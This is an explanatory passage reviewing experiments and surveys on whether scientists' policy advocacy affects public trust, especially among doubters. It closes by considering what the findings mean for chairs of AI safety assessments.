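The communication researcher John Kotcher and several colleagues ran the best-known experiment on advocacy. They showed more than 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional weather forecaster, Dr David Wilson. The post had six versions. In the most neutral, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide had recently passed 400 parts per million. In three others, he described the risks, weighed the pros and cons of possible remedies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he supported a specific policy, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear plants.

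Wilson's credibility was much the same in five of the versions and fell slightly when he called for nuclear power. His posts did not affect trust in other climate scientists. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the researchers suspected people were reacting to the policy rather than to the advocacy itself. The experiment did not cover rallies, newspaper columns or statements by institutions. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the results, warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

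Some of the same researchers then tested whether the choice of policy mattered. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper column by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only information, added a mild proposal such as signs about handwashing, or added a controversial one such as compulsory flu jabs. Readers rated his credibility from 1 to 8.

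The call for compulsory flu jabs lowered Wilson's rating by 0.38 points, about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation. The controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26. On climate change, the mild proposal raised it by 0.29 and the controversial one made no difference. On marijuana, neither proposal had a clear effect.

In a Dutch experiment reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) asked 996 people to read a professor's text on replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor more credible on average when he urged them to do it, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they did not feel more inclined to act. The researchers deliberately chose an uncontroversial subject, so their result is weak evidence of how readers would judge a scientist who advocated a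 carbon tax.

van Sebille and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of the United States and Germany that is more relevant to assessments. Advocacy did not make a scientist seem less honest or trustworthy, but it did make the scientist seem less objective. A campaigning researcher might accept that cost. The chair of an assessment has more to lose, because readers expect the chair to weigh evidence fairly for people who disagree about policy.

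In an experiment that Beall and colleagues summarise, people who believed that climate scientists mainly want to inform the public lost trust when they read a persuasive message, while those who expected persuasion responded well to it. A panel that promises not to prescribe policy has told readers to expect information, so it risks losing their trust when its press releases call for action.

*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they were doing.

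Scientists who state their values may also lose some trust. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 494 Americans who read about a scientist studying BPA, a chemical used in plastics. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the scientist 0.75 lower if he said he valued economic growth and 0.31 lower if he said he valued public health than if he mentioned no values. Finding that BPA was harmful raised his rating by 1.05 points, a larger effect than either statement of values. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. *Values disclosures and trust in science*, by Hicks and Lobato, repeated the experiment and found that disclosing values did not generally lower trust, though readers still preferred the scientist who valued public health.

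### Whether neutrality wins over people who doubt

These averages reveal little about the readers an assessment most needs to reassure. If half the readers raise their rating by 0.4 when a scientist supports a carbon tax and the other half lower theirs by as much, the average does not change. The experiments were also too small to study doubters closely. Beall and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, perhaps 70 of them conservatives. They would have needed about 220 conservatives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for flu jabs.

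The clearest evidence about doubters concerns an institution, the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes how a researcher later told a random selection of Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for less of its information on COVID-19. Backing a candidate is far more partisan than suggesting a policy, so an assessment body would probably lose less trust by recommending a carbon tax. But *Nature* lost trust among the people who most needed to hear from a source outside their own party.

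Neutrality seems to prevent some further loss of trust among doubters, but there is little sign that it gains their trust. On climate change, Dr Wilson was no more credible when he gave only information than when he added a controversial proposal. Researchers have also tried messages written for American conservatives, and these did not increase trust in scientists.

Admitting the limits of one's knowledge looks more promising. The plan for the 2026 megastudy cites an experiment in which such admissions raised trust in a fictional climate scientist, and another in which scientists seemed more expert when they presented both sides of an argument. The megastudy will compare 20 approaches, including conversations with AI chatbots, on a large sample of Americans. Its organisers had not collected any data when they registered the plan in April 2026.

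For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Conservatives trusted scientists less in the United States and several European countries, but in most countries political views had no clear relationship with trust. Trust averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country had low trust overall.

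Only 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter took no position on scientists' role in policymaking, and conservatives tended to disapprove of it. People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02) and lowest for openness to other views (3.33). Scientists might therefore gain more trust by listening to critics than by staying silent about policy, although a survey taken at one time cannot prove this.

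### What this evidence can tell AI assessors

None of these experiments tested an AI assessment, and Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general, so the results may not carry over to AI. In 2025 researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, largely because they worried about unintended consequences.

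Industry ties may also matter more for AI. Beall and colleagues cite research in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, and many leading AI experts work for companies that sell the technology. A warning from such an expert could seem more credible because it goes against the employer's interest, or less credible because it makes the product sound powerful.

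An experiment could settle some of this at modest cost. Researchers could show people the same page of the International AI Safety Report, then tell some of them, chosen at random, that its chair had called for a ban on superintelligence, and tell others that a company had commented on the draft. Each group should include several hundred people who already distrust AI experts, because an average over everyone would again hide their reaction.
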